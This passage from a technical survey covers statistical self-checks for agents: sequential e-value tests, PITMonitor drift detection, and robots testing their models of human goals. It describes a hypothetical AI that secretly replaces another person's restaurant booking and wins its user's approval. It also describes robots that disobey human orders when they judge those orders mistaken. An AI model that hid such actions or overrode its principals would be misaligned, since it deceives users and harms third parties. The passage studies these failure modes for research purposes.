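Engineers can also inflate the noise terms, which Gustafsson and Hendeby say can account for all kinds of model errors. Suppose the filter tracking the moving target assumes a process noise of q = 0.1 instead of 0. Its gain then settles at 0.27 instead of falling to 0, and its average lag settles at 0.27 units. Its typical total error is 0.48, close to its reported standard deviation of 0.52, and its expected NIS is 0.94. The model is still false, since it describes a steadily moving target as one that wanders at random,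 but its reported uncertainty is now about right. Redesigning the filter to estimate velocity as well as position would remove the lag.

The amount of inflation can be estimated. Mehra's paper also shows how to estimate the noise terms from the innovations of a filter that fails the correlation test, though Alspach (1972), in *Comments on "On the identification of variances and adaptive Kalman filtering"*, found that the test for whether this estimation is complete needed a modification. Stacey and D'Amico (2019), in *Adaptive and Dynamically Constrained Process Noise Estimation for Orbit Determination*, estimate process noise while the filter is running, for satellites whose motion the model describes imperfectly. *On the Identification of Noise Covariances and Adaptive Kalman Filtering* revisits the estimation of noise terms. But reliable methods remain scarce, and researchers still dispute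 when the data are sufficient to determine these terms.

If a procedure automatically adjusts the noise terms until the NIS looks right, a normal NIS is no longer good evidence that the model is sound. The adjustments may then be the better warning, since an estimate of process noise that keeps rising suggests that the noise term is compensating for something the model leaves out.

When the cause is unclear, the remaining option is to hand the problem to people. Dee warns that attributing a bias to the wrong source forces the whole system to agree with that source, and uses a record of balloon temperatures to show how hard attribution can be. The gap between the model's predictions and the measurements jumped by about 1 degree in 1975 and 1976 because of a mistaken correction to satellite data. It widened again from 1985 to 1990 as weather stations in Australia and the Pacific replaced their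 instruments, and drifted through the 1990s because the model produced too much tropical rain, which warmed it.

In another case that Dee describes, the innovations for a satellite instrument measuring the upper stratosphere rose and fell with the seasons by about 3 degrees, in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. The pattern suggested that the error was in the model rather than the instrument, but confirming this took a careful comparison with independent research data.

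## Sequential tests that stay valid at every moment

Suppose a Kalman filter checks every normalised innovation squared against its 95% range. Even if its model is right, it will raise a false alarm at one step in twenty on average. Its innovations are then independent, so the chance of at least one false alarm by step 100 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. An agent that handed over control at the first alarm would almost certainly do so needlessly within those 100 steps. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) simulated a system that needed a new certificate after each of 100 updates. With the full 5% allowance each time, the chance of an alarm or a failed certificate was 99.2%.

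The problem grows more slowly if each check uses the whole record so far, because successive checks then share most of their data. For the average of normally distributed readings, ten equally spaced checks at the 5% level give a 19% chance of a false alarm, and the chance approaches 100% as the checks continue. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) says statisticians have discussed this since at least the 1940s, when William Feller noticed it in research on extrasensory perception. The paper also cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, of whom 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

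An agent that checks itself while it acts has to test repeatedly. It could keep its total chance of a false alarm to at most 0.05 by using a threshold of 0.05/(t(t+1)) for check number t, since these thresholds add up to 0.05 over an endless run. But by check 100 the p-value would have to fall below about 0.000005. A better approach is to accumulate evidence in a single number that the agent can read at any time without exceeding the 0.05 limit.

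### Betting against a model

A gambler can test the model by betting against it. Before each observation, the gambler buys a ticket that pays a nonnegative amount depending on the outcome. The ticket's price is its expected payoff under the model. If the model is right, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a gambler who becomes rich has found evidence against the model.

An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the tested model is true. It can be read as the payoff of a ticket that costs 1. We can construct such a ticket from any rival forecast. If the model gives outcome x the probability p(x) and the rival gives it q(x), the ticket pays q(x)/p(x). Its expected payoff under the model is the sum of p(x) × q(x)/p(x) over all outcomes, which is the sum of q(x), or 1.

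For example, suppose the model is a fair coin and the gambler thinks the next toss will differ from the last with probability 0.75. The ticket pays 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 if the toss differs and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 otherwise, so it pays 1 on average when the coin is fair.

If the gambler starts with 1 and reinvests everything in each round, the payoffs multiply. Under the model, the resulting wealth is a test martingale, meaning a martingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative. In 1939 Jean Ville proved that if the model is true, the probability that a test martingale ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The proof of Ville's inequality takes only a few steps:

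1. Let the gambler stop on reaching 1/α, or after n rounds if that has not happened. Every bet is fair under the model, so the expected final wealth is still 1.
2. The final wealth is at least 1/α in the runs that reach that level, and at least 0 in the others. The expected final wealth is therefore at least 1/α times the probability of reaching the level within n rounds.
3. That probability is therefore at most α. The bound is the same for every n, so it also covers a run that never ends.

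An agent can therefore check the wealth after every observation and raise an alarm if it reaches 20. If the model is right, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 5%.

### Refuting all nine biases at once

The agent watching the alternating coin has nine hypotheses, and a gambler who wins money betting against one of them may not win any against another. The gambler can therefore open nine accounts, one against each bias, use the same forecasts in all of them, and report only the smallest balance. That balance is the probability the gambler's forecasts gave to the record, divided by the largest probability that any of the nine biases gives it.

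Suppose the gambler assigns a probability of 0.5 to each outcome of the first toss, and then a probability of 0.75 to each later toss differing from the one before. After 13 alternating tosses, the gambler has assigned the record a probability of 0.5 × 0.75¹², or 0.0158. The record contains seven 0s and six 1s. Its probability is 0.000122 under a bias of 0.5, 0.000115 under a bias of 0.4, and lower under the other biases. The evidence against the class is therefore 0.0158/0.000122 = 1.5¹², or about 130.

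| Tosses seen | Best-fitting bias | Evidence against the class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 25 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 86 |
| 13 | 0.5 | 130 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 2,217 |

The evidence passes 20 at toss 9 and 100 at toss 13, which refutes the whole class at the 5% and then the 1% level. Over the same 13 tosses, the agent's belief in a bias of 0.5 rises from 0.11 to 0.29. The gambler's forecasts are also wrong, since the result changes on every toss and not three times in four, but they only have to predict the record better than every hypothesis in the class.

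Dividing by the largest probability keeps the test valid whichever bias in the class is true. Suppose the true bias is 0.4. The largest probability in the class is at least the probability under 0.4, so the reported evidence never exceeds the wealth in the account against 0.4. That wealth is a test martingale, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. The reported evidence therefore also has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. The same argument works for each of the other biases.

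A running measure of evidence with this property is called an e-process. For every hypothesis in the class, there is a test martingale that the e-process never exceeds, so the e-process is an e-value at whatever time one stops. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes the method in machine-learning terms. The class is allowed to overfit, since the test picks its best member after seeing the data, but the gambler is not and must make each forecast before the toss. A gambler who could choose forecasts afterwards would give probability 1 to whatever had happened, and any record with seven 0s and six 1s would then yield evidence of 8,192 against the class.

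A gambler who knows the pattern reaches 100 in seven tosses with nine separate accounts, but would need at least 44 with a single account. In a single account, each ticket would have to cost at least its expected payoff under every one of the nine biases. The gambler could then multiply the money by at most 1/0.9 per toss, because a bias of 0.1 gives a 0 a probability of 0.9, and a bias of 0.9 does the same for a 1.

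If the class contains every bias from 0 to 1, a single account is useless. A ticket can pay at most 1 on a 0, because a coin with a bias of 0 always gives a 0, and at most 1 on a 1, because a coin with a bias of 1 always gives a 1. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) proves that no single-account test can gain evidence against this class, whatever the truth. The paper uses the alternating coin to show that the e-process still works. If the gambler knows the pattern, the e-process doubles with each toss on average and equals 2ᵗ after any even number t of tosses.

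Reporting the poorest account is safe but can be slow. *Anytime-valid goodness-of-fit test by e-spacings* (2026) proposes the same minimum to extend its test from a single hypothesis to a class, and warns that in some settings it has less power than e-values designed for the fastest growth. Other constructions also control false alarms against a whole set of models. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) reports tests of several on 148 simulated cases in which the environment fit the model, with 300 runs of each. In every case, the share of runs with a false alarm stayed below the chosen α.

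### Refuting the average forecast

An agent could also let the gambler bet against its posterior predictive distribution, which it has to compute anyway. Multiplying the agent's successive forecasts gives the average of the hypotheses' probabilities for the whole record, weighted by the prior. The gambler's wealth is then

M = q(record) / Σ w_h p_h(record),

where w_h is the prior weight of hypothesis h. For the alternating coin, M passes 100 at toss 11, two tosses before the evidence against the class does.

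This earlier alarm supports a weaker conclusion, because Ville's inequality now guarantees a false-alarm probability of at most α only when the bias is drawn at random from the agent's prior. For a particular bias h, the sum in the denominator is at least w_h p_h(record), so M is at most 1/w_h times the gambler's wealth in a separate account against h. The expected value of M under h can therefore be as high as 1/w_h. To keep the chance of a false alarm under h below α, the threshold must rise from 1/α to 1/(αw_h). With nine equally weighted biases and α = 0.01, the threshold is 900, which M reaches at toss 16. When testing the whole class, dividing by the average therefore takes three tosses longer than dividing by the maximum.

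The difference is larger with a lopsided prior, such as the earlier one with 0.99 on a bias of 0.1 and 0.00125 on each of the other eight. If the coin is fair and the gambler forecasts 0.5 on every toss, M is about 293 after 20 tosses with ten of each result. That is enough to reject the agent's average forecast at the 1% level, even though the true bias is in the class. As the agent learns, M levels off near 1/0.00125, or 800. The evidence against the class never exceeds 1, because the gambler's forecast is one of the nine hypotheses. To protect the fair coin at the 1% level, the threshold on M would have to be 80,000.

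The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder simulated researchers who stop an experiment once the posterior odds between two hypotheses reach 10 to 1 either way, or after 25 observations. The reported odds were accurate, but Rouder had drawn the true value from the researchers' own prior whenever a hypothesis covered many values. In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, de Heide and Grünwald (2017) show that the odds can be inaccurate when the true value is fixed instead. They also note that researchers often choose priors for convenience and would not bet on them. The same is true of many priors that designers give to artificial agents.

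An alarm against the average means the agent has forecast worse than the gambler, perhaps because of a poor prior that it has since corrected by learning. An alarm against the class is a stronger reason to defer, because if no hypothesis in the class is true, more data will not lead the agent to a true one.

### How long detection takes

How quickly the test detects a problem depends on the growth rate of the gambler's wealth, which is the average logarithm of the factor by which each bet multiplies it. The number of bets needed to reach 1/α is about log(1/α) divided by the growth rate. In the coin example, each winning bet multiplies the wealth by 1.5, so the growth rate is 0.405 per toss (in natural logarithms). For α = 0.01, log(1/α) is 4.61, and dividing by 0.405 gives 11.4, so the gambler needs 12 winning bets after the first toss. A false-alarm rate of one in a million requires only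 35 bets.

Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove a limit on how quickly any such test can reject. Suppose the observations are independent draws from a distribution Q outside the class. A test that is sure to reject the class eventually, with false-alarm probability at most α, needs at least log(1/α)/D observations on average, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from Q to the closest hypothesis in the class.

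The theorem covers successive pairs of tosses of the alternating coin, since every pair is 0, 1, but not single tosses, which depend on each other. The divergence from a bias of 0.5 is 1.386 per pair, or 0.693 per toss. This measure of misfit cancels out of the agent's posterior, but it limits how fast a sequential test can detect the misfit. At the 1% level, the limit is 6.6 tosses. The gambler who knows the pattern needs seven, so hardly any improvement is possible.

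Small faults take much longer to find. Suppose that, under a model, readings with a standard deviation of 1 have a mean of at most 0, but the true mean is Δ. A good test then needs about 2 log(1/α)/Δ² readings when α is small. At the 1% level, this is 37 readings for Δ = 0.5 and 921 for Δ = 0.1. Agrawal and colleagues also show that in problems like this, where the fault can be arbitrarily small, the average wait must grow slightly faster than 1/D for some faults as D shrinks.

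A bet on the wrong kind of fault gains nothing. Suppose the coin repeats 0, 0, 1, 1, and the gambler forecasts that each toss will differ from the last with probability 0.75. Every other toss differs, so the gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 and by 0.5 in turn. The gambler loses a quarter of the money every two tosses and has less than a trillionth of the stake left after 200. Even a bet on the right kind of fault can lose if it is too bold. If each toss instead differs from the last at random 60% of the time, the same gambler still loses, because a forecast of 0.75 makes money only when that rate is above 63%. A forecast of 0.6 would refute the class at the 1% level after about 229 tosses.

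A gambler who does not know the pattern can spread the stake over many alternatives. Ramdas and colleagues spread it over every possible pair of values for two probabilities, that of a 1 after a 0 and that of a 1 after a 1. In effect, the gambler learns from past tosses how each toss depends on the one before. On the alternating coin, this bet passes 100 at toss 12, one toss earlier than the fixed forecast of 0.75, because the gambler grows more confident that the next toss will differ from the last.

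The coin that repeats 0, 0, 1, 1 also defeats this bet, as Ramdas and colleagues point out, because a 0 and a 1 are equally common after either result. A similar gambler who remembers the last two tosses would refute the class at toss 16. But longer memory reduces the evidence, because a gambler who remembers k tosses has 2ᵏ probabilities to learn. After t tosses, this learning divides the evidence by roughly t for k = 1, by t² for k = 2 and by t¹⁶ for k = 5. A gambler who splits the stake among all memory lengths will eventually profit from any pattern that depends on a fixed number of past tosses.

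Still, some faults go undetected whatever the bet. If only the first toss had a different bias and all later ones fit the model, the later tosses would contain no evidence of the fault. The designer of a sequential self-check therefore has to choose which faults to bet on, much as the designer of a predictive check has to choose a test statistic.

### PITMonitor

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) applies these ideas to models already in use. Its method, PITMonitor, checks for changes in a model's calibration using the probability integral transform, which gives each outcome's position within its forecast distribution.

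1. The monitor computes the transform of each new outcome and ranks it among all the transforms so far.
2. It converts the rank into a number between 0 and 1, with a small random adjustment. If the transforms are independent draws from one fixed distribution, these numbers are spread evenly, whatever that distribution is.
3. It bets on the next number using a histogram of the earlier ones. With 100 bins, the payoff is 100 times the share that the histogram gives to the bin where the number falls.
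4. Since it does not know when a change might begin, it divides its stake among all possible starting times, with a share of 1/(τ(τ+1)) for a change at observation τ. It raises an alarm when its total wealth reaches 20.

If the transforms are independent and their distribution never changes, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 5%. The test is less sensitive to late changes, because the share reserved for a change at observation 2,501 is only about one in six million. On its own, that share would have to grow by a factor of about 125 million to set off the alarm.

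Farran tested PITMonitor on FriedmanDrift, an artificial benchmark in which the relation between inputs and outputs changes. He trained a neural network on data from before the change, then simulated 10,000 streams for each of three kinds of change, with 2,500 observations before the change and 2,500 after. For every kind, the monitor raised a false alarm before the change in 3.8% of runs and detected the change in the other 96.2%. The table compares it with ADWIN, an older method that monitors average errors over a window of adjustable length. The last three columns give the mean detection delay, measured in observations.

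| Monitor | Changes detected | False alarms | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Local change that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 96.2% | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 99.1% | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |

ADWIN did better on every measure here, but its guarantee covers a single window, not an endless stream, so its false-alarm rate could be higher over a longer run. Of the other six methods Farran tried, four raised false alarms in about 90% or more of runs.

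PITMonitor performs worst on local change, which begins in one part of the input space and spreads in stages. Farran explains that the early stages barely distort the transforms, so evidence builds slowly. An agent that relied on this alarm would have used a failing model for about three quarters of the period after the change.

The monitor is also narrower than a test of the hypothesis class. A model that is badly calibrated in the same way from the start passes, and one whose calibration improves can set off an alarm. The monitor would miss the alternating coin, because the histogram ignores the order of the transforms. After a change, the monitor adds the new transforms to those it uses for comparison, so the signal fades, and if the monitor reacts too slowly it may miss the change altogether.

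### Monitors that keep firing on real data

PITMonitor's guarantee assumes that the transforms are independent, which was true of the benchmark before each change. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested how a similar assumption holds up on real forecasts. They left three pretrained forecasting models (TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5) unchanged and used a Kalman filter to correct their forecasts as new data arrived. A test martingale monitored the filter's normalised innovation squared, ranking each value within a window of the last 250 and betting that the ranks would be unevenly distributed.

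A martingale value of 20 counted as a sign of lasting change. When the martingale reached it, the system multiplied the filter's process noise by ten and partly reset its variances so that the filter would adapt faster, then restarted the martingale. Han and Qu fixed the design and their criteria beforehand. They used five public data sets on electricity, power transformers, weather and traffic, with three random seeds for each combination of model and data set. They also tested a version with the response to change switched off and another that applied the martingale to a simpler learning method. In total, they did 135 runs on uncorrupted data.

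The monitor raised an alarm in all 135 runs, between 18 and 1,340 times in each. If the guarantee had applied, the expected number of runs with any alarm would have been at most about seven. The guarantee requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, as it is for independent draws from one distribution.

Real data can change, so these alarms were not necessarily false. Han and Qu therefore ran two controls. When they fed the monitor independent artificial scores, it fired in at most 1 of 60 runs, which suggests that its code was sound. When they ran the whole system on stable artificial data, with a fixed pattern and random noise, the monitor fired within 67 steps in all 60 runs. The filter was still adapting, and its scores were not exchangeable even though the data were stable. The alarms were therefore correct about the scores, but the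 system wrongly treated them as evidence of a change in the world. Han and Qu did not isolate which part of the system was responsible.

Responding to the alarms made the filter perform worse. In one stretch of the weather data, the monitor fired every five to ten steps, which kept the filter's process noise high. At the worst step, with TimesFM 2.5, the error was 12 times that of the same filter without the monitor. With the other two models, the monitored filter diverged at that step in all six runs. Han and Qu traced these failures to the partial reset of the variances, combined with an unrealistic setup in which the filter saw the next 96 true values before each update. With realistic delays, the monitored filter never diverged, but its errors were still larger than without the monitor. Even on artificial data with genuine changes, it adapted more slowly than the filter without the monitor.

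One part of the system did help by limiting the influence of unusually large innovations, which greatly reduced the harm from isolated bad readings on several data sets. This benefit did not depend on any guarantee about false alarms. Other sequential detectors used in place of the martingale also raised alarms in all 135 runs.

These results come from one configuration, but the second control is easy to repeat for any agent with a self-check. Han and Qu recommend running the deployed monitor on fault-free data for as long as it will run in use, and reporting how often it fires. They also recommend evaluating the response separately from the detector, since none of the alternatives they discuss limits the harm from responding to a false alarm.

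## Robots that test their model of what people want

The self-checks described so far compare an agent's forecasts with what then happens. An agent that works for someone also needs a model of what that person wants, and it can test this model against the person's behaviour. If the person gives an order that makes no sense under any goal the agent considers possible, either the person has made a mistake or the agent's hypothesis class lacks the right goal. The agent may do better to overrule a mistake, but it should usually defer if it has misunderstood the goal.

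### When disobedience pays

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this choice in a simple game. In each round, a person orders a robot to take one of several actions, and the robot either does so or picks another. Both want the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. Each action has features, such as the speed and smoothness of a route, and its reward is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight. The robot has to infer the weights from the orders. The person is noisily rational, meaning the probability that they order an action is proportional to e^(r/n), where r is the action's reward and n is the person's noise level.

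Milli and colleagues measure obedience, which is the probability that the robot follows an order, and the autonomy advantage, which is the reward the robot expects from its own choice minus the reward from following the order. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of 0. A robot that acts on its average belief about the weights has a positive advantage if its model is correct and the person sometimes errs. As it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for the person.

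The advantage can become negative if the robot's model lacks a feature. Suppose the robot can take three routes, with speeds of 1, 2 and 3, and the person orders the middle one because it is the smoothest. If speed is the only feature in the robot's model, it will never follow this order. A positive weight on speed makes the fastest route best and a negative weight makes the slowest best, so the middle route is never better than both of the others.

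If the robot's model also included smoothness, some weights would explain the order. Irrelevant features would add more ways to explain orders. A robot with missing features therefore obeys less than it would with the right model, and one with extra features obeys more. In the simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with extra features still did better than blindly obedient ones, while robots with missing features sometimes did worse.

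### A test on the first ten orders

Milli and colleagues use this difference to detect missing features:

1. The robot obeys the first ten orders.
2. It considers each of these orders separately, as if it were the first it had ever received, and finds the weights that make that order most probable.
3. It records the share of the ten orders that are the best action under their own fitted weights.
4. If this share is below 1 − ε, where ε is a small number set by the designer, the robot keeps obeying for good. Otherwise, it starts choosing the action that is best under the weights most probable given all the orders so far.

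The rule relies on a theorem that if a robot using the most probable weights would refuse a first order, then no weights could have explained that order. Suppose some weights do explain the order, for example by giving the ordered action a reward of 1 and two alternatives a reward of 0. At a noise level of 2, a person with these weights would give the order 45% of the time. If the weights were ten times larger, the person would give it 99% of the time. The most probable weights after a single order are therefore very large (the designer has to cap their size), and they give the order a probability above one half. Since the most probable order is also the best action, the robot follows it.

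The simulations used ten actions, ten relevant features and a noise level of 2, with weights and feature values drawn from standard normal distributions. The robot with the test had a higher autonomy advantage than the same robot without it when features were missing, and did just as well when none were.

The number of features limits what the test can detect. If the person cares only about features missing from the robot's model, each order looks to the robot like a random choice among the ten actions.

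| Features the robot has | Orders that some weights explain | Chance that all ten orders pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | about 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 55% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 82% | 14% |
| 9 or more | 100% | 100% |

With one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be best, but with nine, each of the ten actions is best under some weights, barring exact coincidences. The test therefore cannot detect that one of ten relevant features is missing, however many orders the robot examines. Milli and colleagues recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few, which makes them more obedient but also weakens this test.

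The test is also weak because it considers each order separately, so it passes even if no single set of weights explains any two of them. A stricter test could require one set of weights to explain all ten orders, but then a single mistake by the person might cause a failure.

Mistakes can cause false alarms in the original test too. If speed is all that matters in the three-route example, no weight explains a mistaken order to take the middle route. If ε is below 0.1 and one order in ten is such a mistake, the robot will obey forever.

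Milli and colleagues have no comparable test for the optimal Bayesian robot, which acts on its average belief about the weights, because this robot may refuse a first order even when its model is right. For example, suppose the robot is 90% sure that the weight on speed is +1 and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is −1. The person, whose noise level is 2, orders the slowest route. This order has a probability of 0.19 if the weight is +1 and 0.51 if it is −1, so the robot's belief in +1 falls only to 77%. The average weight is still positive, so the robot takes the fastest route.

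A designer could simulate how often this robot should refuse first orders, then see whether it refuses more often than that, as in a prior predictive check. But the expected rate would depend on the prior and the assumed noise level. A robot that uses the most probable weights avoids the dependence on the noise level, because a wrong noise level rescales its estimated weights without changing which action is best.

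### Confidence in predictions of a pedestrian

The noise level can be a sign of misspecification, because a person's behaviour looks noisy when the robot's model lacks the reason for it. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to a small flying robot that has to avoid a person walking across a room. The robot assumes that the person is heading for a known goal, and that the probability of each step is proportional to e^(−βc), where c is the extra distance the step adds. Here β measures confidence in the model and is unrelated to the β in Cohen and Hutter's agent. At β = 0, all steps are equally probable, and at high β the person nearly always takes the shortest route.

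The robot keeps a belief over about ten values of β and updates it by Bayes' rule after each step. Suppose it considers only β = 0 and β = 3, and the person can step forward, left, right or back, adding 0, 1, 1 or 2 units of distance respectively. A step to the left has probability 0.25 under β = 0 and 0.045 under β = 3. If the person takes two such steps to avoid a puddle the robot doesn't know about, even odds between the two values become 31 to 1 in favour of β = 0. The robot then predicts a wider range of places the person might go, and changes its path to stay clear.

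Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated the robot flying around them. They compared the changing β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10.

- When people walked straight to a known goal, all three versions performed similarly.
- When people walked around a coffee spill that the robot did not know about, the version with changing confidence usually kept further away from them and also reached its destination sooner.
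- When people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one, all three versions kept similar distances, but the version with changing confidence was several seconds faster.

Surprisingly, constant low confidence was not the safest option around the spill. This may be because the robot rejected points on its path only if the chance of a collision there exceeded 1%. A forecast spread thinly over the whole room can leave many points below that limit, even some close to the person.

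Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) analyse the safety of this approach further in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* and demonstrate it with a small quadcopter flying near a pedestrian. In both papers, the robot responds to low confidence with caution and never hands over a decision. A false alarm therefore does relatively little harm, since the robot only takes a longer route.

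### Confidence in every objective at once

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to a robot learning what someone wants. The robot keeps a joint belief over many possible objectives and a parameter β, called situational confidence. For each pair of objective and β, the probability of a demonstration is proportional to e^(−β × cost), where the cost depends on the objective.

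Suppose a person can demonstrate three ways of moving a cup, and the robot considers two objectives:

| Demonstration | Cost if the aim is to stay near the table | Cost if the aim is to avoid a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 |

The person chooses C because it keeps the cup away from her body, an objective the robot has not considered. If the robot fixes β at 3 and starts with equal belief in both of its objectives, it becomes 95% sure that she wants the cup near the table, even though A would have served that aim better. If it also considers β = 0, with equal prior belief in both values of β, its belief in the table objective rises only to 53%, and it gives β = 0 a probability of 93%.

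At β = 0 every demonstration is equally probable under every objective, so the robot learns nothing about which objective is right. Low confidence therefore reduces learning without a separate rule. But the robot also learns more slowly when its hypotheses are adequate. If the person did want the cup near the table and demonstrated A, the robot with fixed β would be 99.7% sure after one demonstration, while the cautious robot would need three to reach 96%.

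The case β = 0 is much like the catch-all with an invented likelihood, since it treats all behaviour as equally probable. The robot shifts belief toward it only when the behaviour fits the known objectives worse than random choice would. If a known but wrong objective happens to fit fairly well, the robot's confidence can remain high.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working alongside a person should stop and ask for clarification if the most probable value of β is below a threshold under every objective. They recommend setting the threshold with a few simulated demonstrations. In other settings, the robot might ignore the person's input and continue its current plan, which would be the wrong response if the person were trying to prevent an accident.

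### Demonstrations on a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, passing a laptop on the way. The robot's model had three features: the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table, and its distance from the laptop. The model included 19 combinations of weights for these features and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100.

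| What people tried to do | Did the robot know the feature? | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | The correct objective, with high confidence in 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Avoid their own body | No | Low confidence in every objective |
| Avoid their own body, from another starting position | No | High confidence in avoiding the laptop for some demonstrations, low confidence for others |
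| Keep the cup near the table | Yes | No clear objective from a single demonstration, but the correct one from all 12 |

In the third case, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. The robot could explain those demonstrations well, so its confidence was high even though its hypothesis class was wrong. Other people ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations revealed the error. When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, its confidence stayed low, but it still slightly favoured the laptop objective.

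### Learning from a push

People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it moves. The full joint inference is too slow for this, so Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, developed a faster method. The robot compares the person's push u with the smallest push u* that would have changed the known features by the same amount. It estimates confidence as

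β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push.

For example, suppose the robot knows only the cup's height, and the person pushes 3 units down and 4 units sideways. A push of 3 units straight down would have lowered the cup just as much. The squared lengths of the two pushes are 25 and 9, so with k = 2 the estimate is 0.06. If the sideways part had been only 0.5 units, the estimate would have been 4. A large sideways part suggests that the person was trying to change something other than the cup's height.

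The robot converts this estimate into a probability that the correction concerns a known feature, using earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. The higher that probability, the more it adjusts its weights. In data from 12 people who each tried to correct a specified feature, estimated confidence was significantly higher for known features than for unknown ones (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant for unknown features still changed the known ones noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would also have learned from these unintended changes.

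Bobu and colleagues then tested the method while the robot was learning. Another 12 people corrected it in four tasks. In two, the robot carried a cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Everyone used both the new method and a standard one that assumed every push concerned a feature in the model. They used the two in random order and didn't know how either worked.

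When the robot's model lacked the relevant feature, the new method left the robot's movements significantly closer to the desired ones, as measured by their features (p = 0.001). The weights also moved around less during learning (p = 0.0025). People reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but their ratings of how well the robot completed and understood the tasks did not differ significantly. When the model included the feature, there was no significant difference between the methods in movement or in the weights, though a study of 12 people cannot rule out a small disadvantage to the new method.

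The new method keeps the robot from learning something false about what a person wants, but doesn't help it learn what they do want. A robot with no feature for the cup's angle will keep holding the cup at the wrong angle until someone adds that feature or takes over.

### When a missing objective passes for noise

For Bobu and colleagues, perhaps the biggest limitation of their method is that a robot can mistake a wrong hypothesis class for slight noise in the person's behaviour. A richer class makes this more likely because it contains more objectives that roughly fit any given demonstration. They propose collecting more varied data, because a wrong objective that fits one demonstration is less likely to fit many different ones, as the 12 demonstrations in the third arm experiment illustrate. Variety helps only if the demonstrations distinguish between the objectives. If every safe path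 past the person also avoids the laptop, no number of demonstrations will let the robot tell avoiding the person from avoiding the laptop. More generally, some environments cannot be told apart by any check on past data.

Low confidence also does not show whether the robot has the wrong set of objectives or the wrong model of how people act on them, as Bobu and colleagues acknowledge of their method. In their fourth arm experiment, the robot scored a path by its total distance from the table, so the best path was to move the cup almost straight down and then along just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually. They may have wanted a smooth movement, in which case the robot needs a new feature to represent that missing objective, or they may have found the best path hard to demonstrate, in which case it needs a better model of human behaviour.

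Consistent human errors are harder to notice than random ones. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), a co-author of these robot studies, argues that AI systems should stay uncertain about what people want, but that this uncertainty does not protect them from systematically biased feedback. In one of her examples, a user asks an AI system for a table at a full restaurant, and the system secretly replaces someone else's booking. The user sees only the reservation and approves. If such approvals are consistent, an objective that rewards getting reservations by any means will fit them well. A check like the one Bobu and colleagues propose could then report high confidence, even though the user would object on learning what happened.

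Two later papers try to make the diagnosis more specific. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) notes that earlier methods, including those that quantify misspecification, do not identify which features people have taught the robot too little about. Its method finds these features and asks for feedback on them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses a similar diagnosis to choose pairs of movements and asks the person which movement in each pair is better.

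Such questions give the person a smaller role than a full handover, because the robot keeps control and asks only for the information it lacks. But having too little information about a known feature is a different fault from lacking the feature entirely. A person's choice between two movements can show how much they care about the laptop. If the robot has no feature for the person's body, it still has to detect that the answers fit none of its objectives.

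## Environments that no check on past data can tell apart

Self-checks have a general limit that no choice of test statistic removes. The robot that could not distinguish avoiding a person from avoiding a laptop is one example.

Two environments are observationally equivalent for an agent if, under its policy, they give the same probability to every history of actions and observations it could have had so far. A self-check turns the history into a decision whether to raise an alarm. The limit on what it can detect follows in three steps:

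1. The chance of an alarm in an environment is the total probability of all the histories that trigger it.
2. Equivalent environments give each of those histories the same probability.
3. The totals are therefore equal, so the alarm is equally probable in both environments.

The same holds if the check uses random numbers, because a given history then has the same chance of triggering the alarm in both environments.

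Suppose the truth lies outside the agent's hypothesis class but has so far been equivalent to one of its members. If the check has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm under every member, it has had at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm in the real world. For example, a coin might be fair for 1,000 tosses and then land on 1 forever. The agent with nine biases has no hypothesis that describes this coin. But up to toss 1,000, the coin gives every record the same probability as a bias of 0.5 does, so the number of switches, the divided check and a gambler's wealth all behave as they would for a fair coin.

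### Environments that are nearly equivalent

A similar limit applies if the two environments differ slightly. Let P(h) and Q(h) be the probabilities they give to a history h. The total variation distance between them is

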